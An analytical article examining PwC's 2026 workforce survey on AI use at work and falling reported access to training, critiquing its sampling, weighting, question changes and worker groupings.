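# PwC's 2026 workforce survey and the divide in AI skills

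## Who PwC asked, when and how

PwC, a network of accounting and consulting firms, has run the Global Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey of employees since 2019. In the 2026 edition, 64% of workers said they had used artificial intelligence (AI) at work in the past 12 months, up 10 percentage points from the year before, while 51% said they had access to the learning and development resources they need, down 8 points. PwC also sorted workers into four groups by how scarce their skills are and how far they have progressed with AI, and more than half were in the group with neither advantage. *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026), PwC's press release accompanying the results, concludes that a growing divide in AI skills puts most workers at risk of falling behind.

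PwC published the results on 29 September 2026. The trade press covered them the same day, as Woollacott (2026) did in *'Engine room' workers being left behind, says PwC*, and general newspapers followed in October. The Jamaica Gleaner's *PwC study* (2026), from 14 October, is one of the fuller accounts of the global figures. PwC's national firms publish their own countries' results separately. PwC Austria issued two sets through the Austrian press release service APA-OTS, *Gemischte Gefühle unter Österreichs Beschäftigten* (2026) on 8 October and *29 % der Österreicher:innen erwarten deutliche Veränderungen ihrer beruflichen Rolle durch KI* (2026) on 2 December. All of this coverage draws on one dataset, so newspapers that report the same percentage do not independently confirm it.

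### The series and its owner

PwC (2022) called the 2022 edition the third in the series, and PwC's *Global Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2024* (2024) called that year's the fifth, so 2026 is the seventh and there was none in 2020. People Matters' *50% of global workforce are excited or confident about the future* (2021) reported more than 32,500 workers in 19 countries for 2021. The 2022 edition covered 52,195 workers in 44 countries and territories. PwC's *One in four workers looking for new jobs* (2023) reported nearly 54,000 in 46 for 2023, and the 2024 edition covered more than 56,000 in 50. The last two editions each covered just under 50,000 workers in 48 countries and regions. A trend line through the whole series would therefore mix changes in workers' answers with changes in the list of countries.

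PwC has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI and the workforce. Pete Brown, its spokesman on the survey, leads the practice that PwC's *2026 AI Global Jobs Barometer* (2026) says advises organisations "on all aspects of work and workforce". Employers are more likely to buy that advice if they read that most of their staff are falling behind. PwC therefore has a reason to ask questions that bring out a skills problem and to lead with the most worrying comparison. This does not make the percentages wrong, and PwC also publishes results that do not help it sell advice on AI. In the December release from Austria, 35% of AI users said the technology saved them time, and 37% said it left them with less time.

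### The sample

For the 2026 edition, PwC surveyed 49,364 workers in 48 countries and regions and 29 sectors during May and June 2026. That is an average of just over 1,000 people per country or region, but PwC does not spread them evenly. In 2022, each country's share of global GDP guided the size of its sample, according to the method appendix to PwC's *Global Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2022* (2022). The United States had 5,215 respondents that year, China 3,129, India 2,608 and Nigeria 261.

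Later samples are not proportional to the size of each country's workforce either. For the 2025 edition, PwC's *Hong Kong Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025* (2026) reports 1,061 respondents in Hong Kong, and PwC (2026) reports 812 in Indonesia, which has more than thirty times as many people. Austria's 805 respondents in 2026 make up 1.6% of the sample, roughly ten times the country's share of the world's workers. PwC's method note does not mention weighting countries by the size of their workforce. If PwC did not do so, "64% of workers" describes a sample that leans towards rich economies rather than the world's workforce.

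The 2022 appendix also breaks down respondents by type of work, which the short method note for 2026 does not. In 2022, 73% of respondents did professional or administrative work, 15% skilled manual work and 12% semi-skilled or unskilled manual work. PwC left out the self-employed unless they worked in the gig economy, and 84% of the sample worked full time. Office workers probably make up a smaller share of all workers in those 44 countries, which include India, Indonesia and Nigeria. AI that drafts text and summarises documents suits office jobs best, so a sample with too many office workers probably overstates how common AI is at work. The 2026 sample may have the same tilt, but the method note doesn't include enough detail to tell.

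Chance is a poor explanation for an 8-point fall in the global figure, because the sample is so large. For a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). That is less than half a percentage point for all 49,364 people and about 3.5 points for Austria's 805. But the formula assumes that every worker had the same chance of being sampled, and it covers only error that shrinks as a sample grows. If the people who answer don't represent the workforce, surveying more people in the same way does not correct the error.

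### What weighting can and cannot repair

PwC weights its survey answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the known make-up of a population. According to *Daily GenAI users see higher pay, job security and productivity* (2025), it weights the figures in proportion to the gender and age distribution of each country's working population. The 2026 note describes the same procedure, from which PwC infers that workers' views are "broadly representative across all major regions".

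Suppose half of a country's workers are women, but a survey there samples 600 men and 400 women. If 70% of the men and 50% of the women say they use AI, the raw result is 62% (420 men plus 200 women out of 1,000). To correct the imbalance, the survey firm counts each man's answer as 0.83 of an answer (50 divided by 60) and each woman's as 1.25 (50 divided by 40). Men and women then carry equal weight, and the result is 60%. Weighting by age works the same way.

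Now suppose that the 400 women are unrepresentative of working women. Three quarters of them have office jobs, where 60% use AI, and the rest do other work, where 20% do, so 50% of the women in the sample use AI. In the country as a whole, only half of working women have office jobs, so the true figure for women is 40%. Multiplying every woman's answer by 1.25 doesn't change the 50%, so the published result stays at 60%. If the men's figure is right, the correct result is 55%. Weighting by gender and age can correct a shortage of women or of older workers. It doesn't correct for occupation or education, except where these are related to gender and age. It also doesn't correct for the traits that make some people answer surveys and others ignore them.

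How PwC found its respondents therefore matters, but PwC does not disclose this in the method notes to its 2025 and 2026 releases. Even the much longer 2022 appendix adds only that the survey took place online. Commercial surveys of this size often buy their respondents from online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. PwC may well have done the same, but that is a guess. If it did, its respondents fill in online forms in their spare time and have probably tried a chatbot more often than a warehouse worker of the same age and sex who would never join a panel. In any case, an online questionnaire misses workers who are not online.

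This bias could directly distort levels, such as the 64% who used AI, but is less likely to distort changes between years. If PwC's sample overstated AI use by 5 points in both 2025 and 2026, the error would cancel out when one year is subtracted from the other, and the 10-point rise would stand. This assumes that PwC recruited people in the same way both times, which is plausible but not confirmed in the notes.

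### Workers' own word

Respondents describe their own situation, and nobody checks their answers against payrolls, training records or software logs. Answers about AI use can be wrong because some people use AI inside ordinary office software without noticing, and others have a reason to hide it. In 2024, more than one in ten of the workers who had not used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) at work told PwC that their employer did not allow it.

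The training measure depends even more on workers' judgement. PwC's *Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey* (2026) counts workers as having "access" if they "moderately or strongly agree" that they have the learning and development resources they need at work. It does not count courses, hours or money. A worker whose agreement falls just below "moderately" drops out of the group, even if the employer has cut no training. This can happen when the worker's needs grow faster than the training on offer. The wording of the question also changed. In 2024 PwC asked whether employers provided adequate opportunities to learn new skills that would help a worker's career, and 46% agreed at least moderately. In 2025 it asked about access to the resources workers need, and 59% did. Because the questions differ, these figures do not show a 13-point improvement.

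Even the scarcity of a worker's skills, which PwC uses in forming its groups, has in the past been based on workers' own opinions. In 2022 PwC classed workers as having scarce skills if they agreed that their country lacked people able to do their kind of work, and 29% did. Some of them will have overestimated how scarce their skills were.

Self-reports are still useful. An employer's records may list a course that was open to every employee but that none had time to take, and employees are better placed to report that. Asking workers is also almost the only way to find out whether they have what they need. Their answers are evidence of how they see their position, but other data are needed to measure how much training employers provide.

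### Different people each year

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 uses a repeated cross-section, meaning that PwC surveys a new set of workers each year and compares the averages. A longitudinal survey would return to the same people. PwC describes no such follow-up for its workforce survey, though it has done one with chief executives.

PwC's *CEO confidence holds steady despite geopolitical disruption and rising costs* (2026) reports a follow-up survey of 351 chief executives who had answered the firm's annual survey some months before. PwC ran the follow-up between 15 May and 22 June 2026, almost the same weeks in which it surveyed workers. The share of executives who were very or extremely confident about their company's revenue over the next year rose from 39% to 42%. Yet 33% reported more confidence than before and 26% reported less, and these opposite changes nearly cancelled out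 in the overall share. If PwC had asked the same confidence question of a fresh sample, it would have seen only the 3-point rise.

PwC has only averages for workers. The fall in access from 59% to 51% could mean that 8 workers in every 100 lost access and nobody gained it, but it could equally mean that 20 lost it and 12 others gained it. An employer would want to respond differently in each case.

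Comparing years in a repeated cross-section also requires similar samples and unchanged questions, and PwC's surveys may not meet those conditions. In 2024, 61% of workers said they had used generative AI at work in the past 12 months. In 2025, 54% said they had used AI for their role. Generative AI is only one kind of AI, so the 2025 figure should be higher unless people were giving the technology up, but daily use of generative AI rose from 12% to 14% over the same period. The change in wording probably explains the drop, though a different mix of respondents or countries could have contributed. Either way, the 10-point rise to 64% in 2026 starts from a low base. The rise from 2024 is 3 points, though that comparison may also be unreliable.

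The Austrian results raise a similar doubt. The share of Austrian workers who look forward to going to work fell from 66% to 49% between the two latest editions, while the share who feel secure in their jobs rose from 63% to 70%. With about 800 people in each sample, chance could explain a change of roughly 5 points, but not 17. Austrian workers' enthusiasm may really have fallen that fast, or PwC may have reached a somewhat different set of Austrians or asked them somewhat differently.

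PwC did the 2025 fieldwork from 7 July to 18 August and the 2026 fieldwork in May and June, so the two surveys were closer to ten months apart than a year. Respondents in both editions answered about the previous 12 months, so the two periods overlap by several weeks. If anything, the 10-point rise in AI use slightly understates the pace over a full year.

The more serious limit is that the survey is a repeated cross-section, so it does not follow the same workers from year to year. It shows that more workers used AI in 2026 and that fewer felt they had the training they need. It cannot show whether the people who took up AI that year lost access to training, or whether they had plenty of it and the loss fell on colleagues who have never used a chatbot.

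## AI use rose while reported access to training fell

PwC's case for a growing divide in AI skills starts from three averages, two of which rose between 2025 and 2026 while the third fell.

| Share of workers who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used any AI at work in the past 12 months | not comparable | 54% | 64% | +10 points |
| use generative AI at work every day | 12% | 14% | 22% | +8 points |
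| have access to the learning and development resources they need | not comparable | 59% | 51% | −8 points |

Daily use rose by 2 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, then by 8 points between 2025 and 2026. Workers who used AI but not daily made up 40% of the sample in 2025 (54% minus 14%) and 42% in 2026, so daily use accounted for most of the net growth. About a quarter of AI users were daily users in 2025, and about a third were in 2026. The Jamaica Gleaner also reports that 59% of workers expect to use AI tools more over the next year, a group that can include people who already use AI every day.

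The share of all workers reporting access to training fell from 59% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026) makes clear that the 2026 figure covers all workers. PwC's 2025 press release also led with 51%, but that figure covered only non-managers, so comparing the two headline figures would wrongly suggest that nothing changed.

### National results

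AI use is growing at different speeds in different countries. According to PwC's *Motivation looking for direction* (2026), the UK edition of the survey, 56% of British workers used AI at work, up 4 points, and daily use of generative AI rose from 15% to 19%. Daily use of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks and make some decisions by themselves) stayed at 7%. The UK increase in overall use is less than half the global increase, so some other countries must have gained more than 10 points. PwC (2026) puts AI use in Ireland at 51%, also well below the global 64%. In Indonesia, PwC found that use had already reached 69% in 2025.

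These changes are uncertain because the national samples are small. With 1,000 respondents in each year, the margin of error on a change is about 4.4 points, so chance alone could produce the UK's 4-point rise.

Year-on-year national figures for access are harder to find. In 2025, 66% of American workers said they had the resources they need, according to PwC's US edition, and the trade site HRHeadquarters reports 57% for Ireland. In Austria, just under half said in 2026 that they had enough access, according to the October release on APA-OTS. That is close to the new global average, but without a 2025 figure for comparison, it is unclear whether access fell there.

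### Pace of change, workload and fatigue

In its summary of the 2026 results, PwC writes that access to training fell "even as AI use and the pace of workplace change accelerate". PwC (2024) had already found that 62% of workers had seen more change at work in the past year than in the 12 months before, and that 44% did not understand the purpose of the changes. A survey by the communications firm Edelman (2026) found that three in four employees had been through at least one major workplace transformation in the past year, and more than four in ten had been through three or more. The introduction of AI was the most common kind, ahead of changes of strategy and layoffs. This is good evidence that change is widespread, but weaker evidence that it is speeding up, because showing that would require answers to the same question from an earlier year.

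Workload is relevant because training takes time. In 2024, 45% of workers worldwide said their workload had increased significantly over the past year. In the 2026 Irish edition, about a third said so, and about the same share had learned new tools or technologies. PwC concludes that some Irish workers' current jobs may leave them little time to prepare for their next ones. Those workers might well say they lack the resources they need, even if their employers offer plenty of courses.

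In the 2026 survey, 27% of workers said that fatigue or burnout was affecting their productivity. PwC's full report for 2025 describes nearly half of workers as fatigued, and the Danish edition, PwC's *Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025* (2025), gives 43% for Denmark. These results don't show whether fatigue has eased or worsened, because the 2025 question was about feeling tired, and many people who are tired still get as much work done.

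More workers named economic uncertainty as a threat to their job security than named automation by AI. Only about a third had money left at the end of the month, compared with 45% in 2024. According to the Irish edition, 42% of workers globally could pay their bills in 2026 but had little or nothing left over, 14% struggled to pay some or all of them, and 62% said that living costs had a moderate or major impact on them at work. Workers who fear losing their jobs in a downturn have a reason to want more training whether or not they use AI, since new skills would help them find other work.

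### Could chance explain the fall?

Both years' samples contribute random error to the difference between them. For two simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p* is the share with access and *n* the number of respondents in each year. With 59% of 49,843 workers in 2025 and 51% of 49,364 in 2026, the result is 0.6 points. Rounding matters more than that. PwC publishes whole percentages, so 59% could be anything from 58.5% to 59.5%, and the true gap between the two samples could be anything from 7 to 9 points.

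Weighting makes the margin somewhat wider, because an answer that counts for more also adds more random error. A common approximation multiplies the variance (the quantity under the square root) by the average of the squared weights and divides the result by the square of the average weight. In the earlier example, where each man counted as 0.83 of an answer and each woman as 1.25, this raises the variance by 4% and the margin of error by 2%. PwC's actual weights probably vary more, but even if they doubled the variance, the margin would be only 0.9 points.

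Chance could explain the whole fall only if the variance were about 170 times as large as the formula gives. PwC's 49,000 respondents would then provide no more precision than about 300 randomly chosen workers a year. No plausible weighting reduces precision that much, so the difference between the two samples needs another explanation.

### Changes in the question

Accounts of the 2026 survey describe the item on access to training in almost the same words as in 2025. They do not include the answer options, so whether PwC kept the same scale is unconfirmed.

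A changed response scale could matter a good deal, but the most obvious changes would not produce a modest fall. The phrase "moderately or strongly agree" implies that respondents could also agree more weakly, and that PwC left those answers out of its 59%. If PwC had replaced these options with a plain "agree" in 2026, some of the weak agreers would have chosen it, and reported access would have risen. If PwC had counted only strong agreement, reported access would probably have fallen by much more than 8 points. A subtler change, such as adding a "don't know" option, could have caused a fall of about that size.

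PwC's earlier reporting suggests that the question about access to training stayed the same. Its 2025 release compared daily AI use with the year before but gave no earlier figure for any AI use (54%), where the question's wording had changed. Having left out that doubtful comparison, PwC would be taking a risk if it used another in the subheading of its 2026 release, where it reports the fall in access. This evidence is indirect, and PwC could settle the matter by publishing both questionnaires.

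Survey researchers know that the order of questions can also affect answers. For the 2026 edition, PwC analysed how AI affected the quality of people's work, their skills and their creativity, and how they saw the demand for those skills. If workers answered questions on these topics just before the one on training, some may have judged their training by how well it prepared them for AI, whereas a year earlier they would have considered their whole job. That would lower the figure even if the wording stayed the same, though it is speculation that this happened here.

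The 46% from 2024 cannot be added to the trend, because PwC asked that year about learning opportunities that the employer provided. A bookkeeper whose employer offers no courses but who can look up everything she needs on the office computer could reasonably have answered no in 2024 and yes in 2025. Adding the 46% would produce a series of 46%, 59% and 51%, which would make 2025 look like a peak when it may not have been one.

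### Changes in who answered

PwC may have reached a different mix of workers in 2026. The AI figures help to test this, because people who use AI more also tend to report better access. In 2025, 75% of daily users said they had the resources they needed, compared with 59% of infrequent users. A change in the share of AI enthusiasts in the sample should therefore move AI use and access in the same direction, but PwC found more AI use and less access. If 8 workers in every 100 had moved from infrequent to daily use, and each group had kept its 2025 level of access, overall access would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points.

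Daily use of generative AI must have grown among office employees, manual workers or both, because a larger share of office employees in the sample could not alone explain the 2026 figure of 22%. In 2025, 19% of office employees and 5% of manual workers used generative AI daily. At those rates, even a sample made up entirely of office employees would have shown only 19%.

Seniority is a more promising explanation, since access in 2025 ranged from 51% of non-managers to 66% of managers and 72% of senior executives. If those three groups cover the whole sample, an average of 59% means that non-managers made up between roughly 47% and 62% of it. At least 38% of respondents would then have been managers or executives, which is a lot for a workforce survey. The overall figure also depends on how many managers answer. Ten more non-managers in every hundred respondents would have lowered it by 1.5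 to 2 points. But the average would have fallen to 51% only if PwC had surveyed no managers or executives.

PwC may also have changed which countries it surveyed, although it covered 48 countries and regions both times. If it had replaced the United States, which supplied 8% of respondents in 2025, with countries where access was 20 points lower, the global figure would have fallen by 1.6 points. An 8-point fall would have required moving 40% of the sample across the same gap, and a change that large would probably have attracted comment.

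PwC also counted 29 sectors in 2026, one more than in 2025. PwC may only have split an existing sector in two, which would not affect the overall figure for access to training. If the extra sector was new and of average size, it made up about 3.4% of the sample. Even if nobody in it had access to training, the overall figure would fall by only 2 points. If access there was 20 points below average, still a very bad result for a whole industry, the figure would fall by 0.7 points.

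The surveys also ran in different months, July and August in 2025 and May and June in 2026. Many workers in the northern hemisphere take their holidays in July and August, and rested people may judge their employers more kindly, which would have made the 2025 figure slightly too high. But a holiday effect should also appear in other questions about work, and Austrians felt more secure in their jobs in May and June 2026 than they had the summer before.

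Together, a few more non-managers, a few different countries and a new sector with low reported access to training might take 3 or 4 points off the global figure. It is unlikely that all these changes would lower the figure, and even if they did, about half of the fall would remain.

### A general shift in mood

People who are unhappy at work may give worse answers about everything, including training. The Austrian results allow a partial check of this. The share of Austrian workers who look forward to going to work fell by 17 points, and the share who are satisfied fell from 71% to 64%. The share with money left at the end of the month fell from 44% in 2024 to 38% and then 34%. Workers' mood seems to have worsened, yet the share who feel secure in their jobs rose by 7 points over the same year, which a general slump in mood should have prevented. Austrian workers seem to have judged different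 parts of their working lives separately, so their answers about training probably reflect more than mood.

The fall in satisfaction is doubtful because PwC may have changed the question. In 2025 it reported the share of workers who felt satisfied at least once a week, which was 70% worldwide and 79% in Denmark. The Austrian release for 2026 describes workers who are satisfied with their job. If the new question was about the job in general, the 71% and 64% figures measure different things. They may still be comparable, since the release may have just shortened the description.

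In Ireland, 79% of workers were satisfied with their job in 2026 and 89% were proud of their work. PwC describes this level of engagement as close to the global level.

Edelman's survey of many countries found that trust in "my employer" fell by 5 points between August 2024 and 2026, to 74%, the first decline since 2021. The share of employees who worry about losing their jobs rose by 4 points to 77%, and a quarter thought they were likely to be laid off within a year, up 6 points. This trend in job security is the opposite of Austria's, so Austria may be a poor guide to the rest of the world. Workers who trust their employer less may also be less willing to agree that it gives them what they need, which could well account for some of the 8 points. But Edelman measured its 5-point fall over a longer period than the ten months or so between PwC's surveys, and trust in employers is broader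 than training. Mood would have to affect answers about training more strongly than answers about trust to account for all 8 points.

### Resources measured against need

Reported access can also fall because workers come to need more training. For example, a hypothetical company gives each of its 100 employees ten hours of training a year. In 2025, 59 of them need ten hours or less and say they have enough. The company then introduces AI software that takes everyone two more hours to learn. Eight of those 59 had needed more than eight hours, so they now need more than ten. In the next survey, reported access falls from 59% to 51%, although the company still gives each employee ten hours.

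The Jamaica Gleaner reads the results as a sign that AI adoption is advancing faster than some organisations' investment in workforce development. That could be true whether employers cut this spending or raised it more slowly than needs grew, and PwC's figures cannot show which happened.

A growing need for training fits the timing of the fall in reported access well. Daily use of generative AI grew by more than half in less than a year, and people who have just started to rely on a tool tend to discover how much they don't know about it. Before they used AI, they had little reason to miss a course on checking its output. A worker can therefore learn a great deal from AI over a year and still report less access to training.

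AI can also reduce the need for training by teaching workers itself. A worker can ask a chatbot how to build a spreadsheet formula instead of taking a course, and Edelman found that 36% of employees think AI is better than their manager at teaching new technical skills, while 17% prefer the manager. If this effect were stronger than the need for training that AI creates, more workers should have said they had the learning resources they need as AI use rose, but fewer did. Perhaps many workers don't think of a chatbot as a learning resource, or perhaps employers did cut back on training and AI made up for only part of the loss.

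PwC already has the data to better test why reported access to training fell. If rising need is the main cause, access should have fallen most in the countries and sectors where AI use grew fastest, and less in places where it grew slowly, such as the UK. If employers cut training to save money, access should have fallen most where business was weakest, regardless of AI use.

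## The four groups of workers and who has access to training

Overall, 51% of workers report access to training, but access varies widely. PwC split its respondents once by how scarce their skills are in the labour market and once by how strong their AI capabilities are, which produced four groups. Human Resources Director's *These 'key' workers feel left out of learning and development access* (2026) lists the groups' shares.

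| | Far along in learning AI | Not far along in learning AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | Front-runners, 14% | Indispensables, 11% | 25% |
| Less scarce skills | AI insurgents, 18% | Engine room, 56% | 74% |
| Total | 32% | 67% | 99% |

The shares add up to 99% because PwC rounds each of them.

More than half of the workers with scarce skills are far along with AI, compared with about a quarter of the rest. If scarce skills and progress with AI were unrelated, about 8% of workers would be front-runners (25% of 32%), but PwC found 14%. Employers may give AI tools first to the people who are hardest to replace, or scarce skills may be common in the occupations that AI suits best. Confident people may also simply rate themselves highly on both.

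### How PwC decides who belongs where

Scarcity is probably the worker's own judgement, but this is unconfirmed because accounts of the 2026 survey name the two dimensions without giving the questions or cut-offs. The 25% of workers with scarce skills in 2026 is close to the 29% in 2022, when PwC relied on workers' own view of shortages in their country, so it may have used a similar question again. Woollacott describes the indispensables as having scarce skills "that employers value highly", which sounds like an additional condition. Workers would have to judge that too, unless PwC matched their occupations to outside data on pay or vacancies.

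The published totals narrow down where PwC set its threshold for counting workers as far along with AI. It counts 32% of workers as far along, while 64% used AI in the past year and 22% use generative AI every day. Having used AI is not enough, since half of the people who used it don't meet the threshold. Daily use of generative AI can't be a requirement either, because at least 10% of workers meet the threshold without it.

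The same totals show that more than a third of engine-room workers used AI at work in the past year, assuming that PwC put everyone in the sample in one of the four groups. The engine room makes up 56% of all workers, and about 36% of all workers had not used AI at work in that time. Even if all of those non-users were in the engine room, the remaining 20 or so percentage points would be people who had used it.

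It is less clear whether PwC measures how much people use AI or how much they gain from it. The AI insurgents are workers "using AI to deliver more", which describes a result. A Chinese news report on the mainland edition, 上观新闻's *普华永道：AI加速融入中国内地职场* (2026), says that PwC grouped workers by their advantage in using AI. The distinction affects how to read Pete Brown's statement, in Human Resources Director, that most workers have yet to gain as much from AI and skills as the front-runners. If PwC put people in the engine room because they reported few benefits from AI, his statement only repeats the group's definition.

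A similar problem could affect the results on training. Human Resources Director describes the engine room as workers with limited access to learning, innovation and meaningful AI use. If PwC used answers about learning opportunities to form the groups, some of the difference in access between them results from how PwC defined them. The difference is a real finding if PwC used only scarcity and AI capability, but nobody outside PwC can tell which method it used without the list of questions.

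The Chinese results suggest that PwC applies one standard to every country. If it had ranked workers within each country and placed, say, the top third above the line on AI, the engine room would be about the same size everywhere. In mainland China, where PwC surveyed about 2,400 people, just over 40% are in a group that 上观新闻 calls "traditional" employees, which seems to be the engine room. The global figure is 56%, and random error in the Chinese figure is only about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

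### Access, job security and rewards

Front-runners are the most likely to have the learning and development resources they need, at 79%, and engine-room workers are the least likely, at 39%. The published figures also imply an average for the two groups in between. Out of 99 workers, 51% or about 50.5 have access. Front-runners account for 11.1 of them (79% of 14) and the engine room for 21.8 (39% of 56). The remaining 17.6 must come from the 29 AI insurgents and indispensables, so access in those two groups averages

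17.6 / 29 ≈ 61%.

Rounding in the published figures could move this by about 3 points in either direction.

Access may still differ a good deal between the two groups. Neither group's rate can be above 79% or below 39%, so the rate among AI insurgents could be between about 49% and 74%. If it is near the top of that range, training goes mainly to people who are good with AI, whether or not their skills are scarce. If it is near the bottom, training goes mainly to people who are hard to replace, including those who have made little progress with AI. The second result would worry an employer trying to spread AI skills much more, because it would mean the AI insurgents had learned what they know with little help.

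The groups differ almost as sharply in how secure they feel in their jobs. Canadian HR Reporter says that 85% of front-runners are confident in their job security, compared with only half of the engine room. Among all daily AI users the figure is 68%, so something besides frequent AI use must contribute to front-runners' confidence. The obvious explanation is that their skills are scarce, but if PwC measures scarcity by asking workers, the result is partly circular. A nurse who tells PwC that her country is short of nurses, for example, has a good reason to feel secure in her job and is unlikely to say that she is worried about losing it.

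Employers are also less likely to reward engine-room workers for using AI, learning new skills or challenging existing ways of working. Accounts of the survey don't include percentages for this, so the difference could be small. The lack of reward may help keep these workers in the engine room, since it gives them little reason to learn AI. Employers may also reward them less because they rarely use AI. That is a weaker explanation for the result on learning new skills, since many skills don't involve AI.

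### How many workers lack access

Human Resources Director opens its article by reporting that more than half of the workforce feel shut out of learning and development. This misreads the survey by counting everyone in the engine room, which makes up 56% of the workforce. In fact, 39% of that group say they have what they need, as the article reports further down. Multiplying each group's share of the workforce by its level of access shows how workers with and without access are distributed across the groups.

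| Out of every 100 workers | Have access | Lack access |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runners | 11 | 3 |
| AI insurgents and indispensables | 18 | 11 |
| Engine room | 22 | 34 |
| Total | 51 | 48 |

Engine-room workers who lack access to training make up about 34% of all workers and about 70% of everyone who lacks access. Across all four groups, just under half of workers lack access.

The engine room is so large that it also has twice as many workers with access to training as the front-runners (22 of every 100 workers, compared with 11). An employer that gave all its extra training to the engine room would reach most of the workers who need it, but also many who already have enough. It would miss the 14 of every 100 workers who are in other groups and lack access.

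"Shut out" is also too strong for some of the 34%. If PwC counts only moderate or strong agreement, as it did for a similar question about learning opportunities in 2024, then workers who agreed slightly are counted as lacking access, though few of them would call themselves excluded.

### Who intends to leave

The title of PwC's press release warns that companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees. Nearly three in ten front-runners told PwC they were very likely to change employers within 12 months, compared with 19% of all workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner. If "nearly three in ten" means 29%, the other three groups average about 17%.

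Front-runners are therefore more likely to leave, but there are so few of them that they make up only about a fifth of the workers who say they are very likely to go (29% of 14% is about 4%, out of 19% overall). An employer may still care more about losing front-runners if they are harder to replace.

Stated intentions are also a weak guide to how many people will resign. In its 2024 report, PwC found that more workers expected to change employers than during the "great resignation" of 2022, when unusually many people quit, but it conceded that the labour market might not reflect this. Many people say they will leave and then stay because they find nothing better or lack the time to look.

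Front-runners may be more likely to leave because their skills are scarce, rather than because they use AI. Of the workers who were likely to switch employers in 2024, 76% agreed that they could easily find a new job that used their skills. People with scarce skills have good reason to think so, whether or not they use AI. The figure for the indispensables would help separate these explanations, since they have scarce skills but have made less progress with AI. If nearly three in ten of them also expect to leave, scarcity is probably the reason, but if only 17% do, AI skills probably matter too.

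Good access to training does not seem to be enough to keep people. In 2024, almost half of workers said the chance to learn new skills was a key factor in whether they stayed with an employer, and those likely to switch were nearly twice as likely to weigh it heavily. Yet front-runners, who have the best access to training of the four groups, are more likely than average to plan a move. Without the training, they might be even more eager to leave, which PwC's averages can't rule out.

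### Whether the divide has grown

PwC calls the divide in AI skills "growing", but the four groups appear to be new in 2026. The 2022 edition measured the scarcity of workers' skills but did not combine it with AI capability. The 2024 report does not use the groups, and accounts of the 2026 results give no earlier shares for them. The gap in access between front-runners and the engine room is wide, at 40 points, but showing that it has widened would require earlier figures for groups formed in the same way.

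Access to training was already unequal before PwC used the four groups or wrote about an AI divide. In 2024, PwC compared workers by whether their jobs required specialist training. Among workers whose jobs did not, 36% agreed that their employer provided adequate opportunities to learn useful skills, and workers in specialist jobs were more than twice as likely to agree. That gap of more than 36 points is close to the 40 points between front-runners and the engine room two years later. However, the question and the groups were both different, so the two gaps can't be used to measure how much the divide changed.

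A better test is to measure the same gap in both years. For 2025, PwC's *What's on workers' minds as organisations adopt AI* (2026), a blog post from 8 January, reports that 75% of daily AI users and 59% of infrequent users had access to training, a gap of 16 points. For 2026, the Jamaica Gleaner compares the two groups on job security, trust in senior management and confidence about learning new skills, but not on access to training, so these sources don't show whether the gap has changed.

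The missing 2026 figure for daily users would have to be above about 66% for the gap in access between them and other workers to have widened since 2025, and below that for it to have narrowed. This threshold can be worked out from the overall averages. In 2025, daily users were 14% of workers and 75% of them had access. The overall average was 59%, so about 56% of other workers had access, a gap of 19 points. In 2026, daily users were 22% of workers and the overall average was 51%. The gap would still be 19 points if about 66% of daily users and 47% of other workers had access.

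Either outcome is plausible, because so many people became daily users in the meantime. Suppose the original 14% kept their 75% access, while the 8% who joined them had the 59% typical of infrequent users. Average access among daily users would then be 69%, 23 points higher than among other workers. If both the original users and the newcomers had also lost the 8 points that the average worker lost, the figure would be 61% and the lead would have shrunk to 13 points. PwC must have the real number, which would be much better evidence about a growing divide than the four groups are.

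The same difficulty applies to the gap by seniority, because accounts of the 2026 survey don't include new figures for it. In 2025, 51% of non-managers and 72% of senior executives had access, a gap of 21 points. PwC concluded in its January post that non-managers were "falling ever further behind" senior executives, although it used only one year's figures. If every rank had since lost 8 points, access among non-managers would now be 43% and the gap would be unchanged. A figure well below 43% would suggest that the gap had widened, provided that the mix of ranks in the sample stayed the same.

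Senior employees also use AI more often. In 2024, about one in five senior executives and 17% of managers used generative AI daily, compared with 12% of all workers. Some of the gap in access to training between daily and infrequent users is therefore probably due to seniority. Employers who offer more training to managers would create such a gap even if they ignored who used AI.

A stronger argument for PwC's word "growing" is that unequal access to training can widen the gap in skills even if the gap in access stays the same. If one worker gets ten hours of training every year and another gets five, the first will have had 20 more hours than the second after four years. The January post seems to rely on this argument when it predicts that workers who already use AI "look likely to extend their lead". Its evidence is the 75% and the 59%, which describe access in one year and not how fast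 anyone was learning.

The prediction depends on how quickly latecomers can catch up. People probably learn more from their first few hours with a chatbot than from the next few, so a beginner who gets half as much training may still close some of the gap. The share of workers who use AI daily rose by 8 percentage points in less than a year, which suggests that starting late is not a major obstacle to regular use. If PwC had applied its 2026 cut-offs to the 2025 sample, it would probably have found a larger engine room, because fewer people used AI then. The front-runners may well be pulling further ahead, but the number of workers behind them has probably fallen.

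### From the engine room to "left behind"

PwC infers from these results that most workers are "at risk of being left behind". Brown, whom Woollacott quotes, argues that the workforce is starting to move at different speeds. Workers with scarce skills and strong AI capabilities, he says, are becoming more confident and more mobile, while more than half of workers do not benefit in the same way. He wants employers to keep developing the people who use AI every day, but not at the expense of everyone else.

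The argument is reasonable if AI skills will soon matter in most jobs. Engine-room workers would then need training more than anyone and have the least access to it. They also can't assume that AI will leave their work unchanged. In mainland China, only 2% of workers said that AI had not significantly affected their work over the past 12 months, according to 上观新闻. Even if all of them were in the "traditional" group, about 95% of that group would still have felt its effects. PwC's Chinese consultants recommend helping these employees keep pace while leaving the front-runners room to innovate, which is much the same as Brown's advice.

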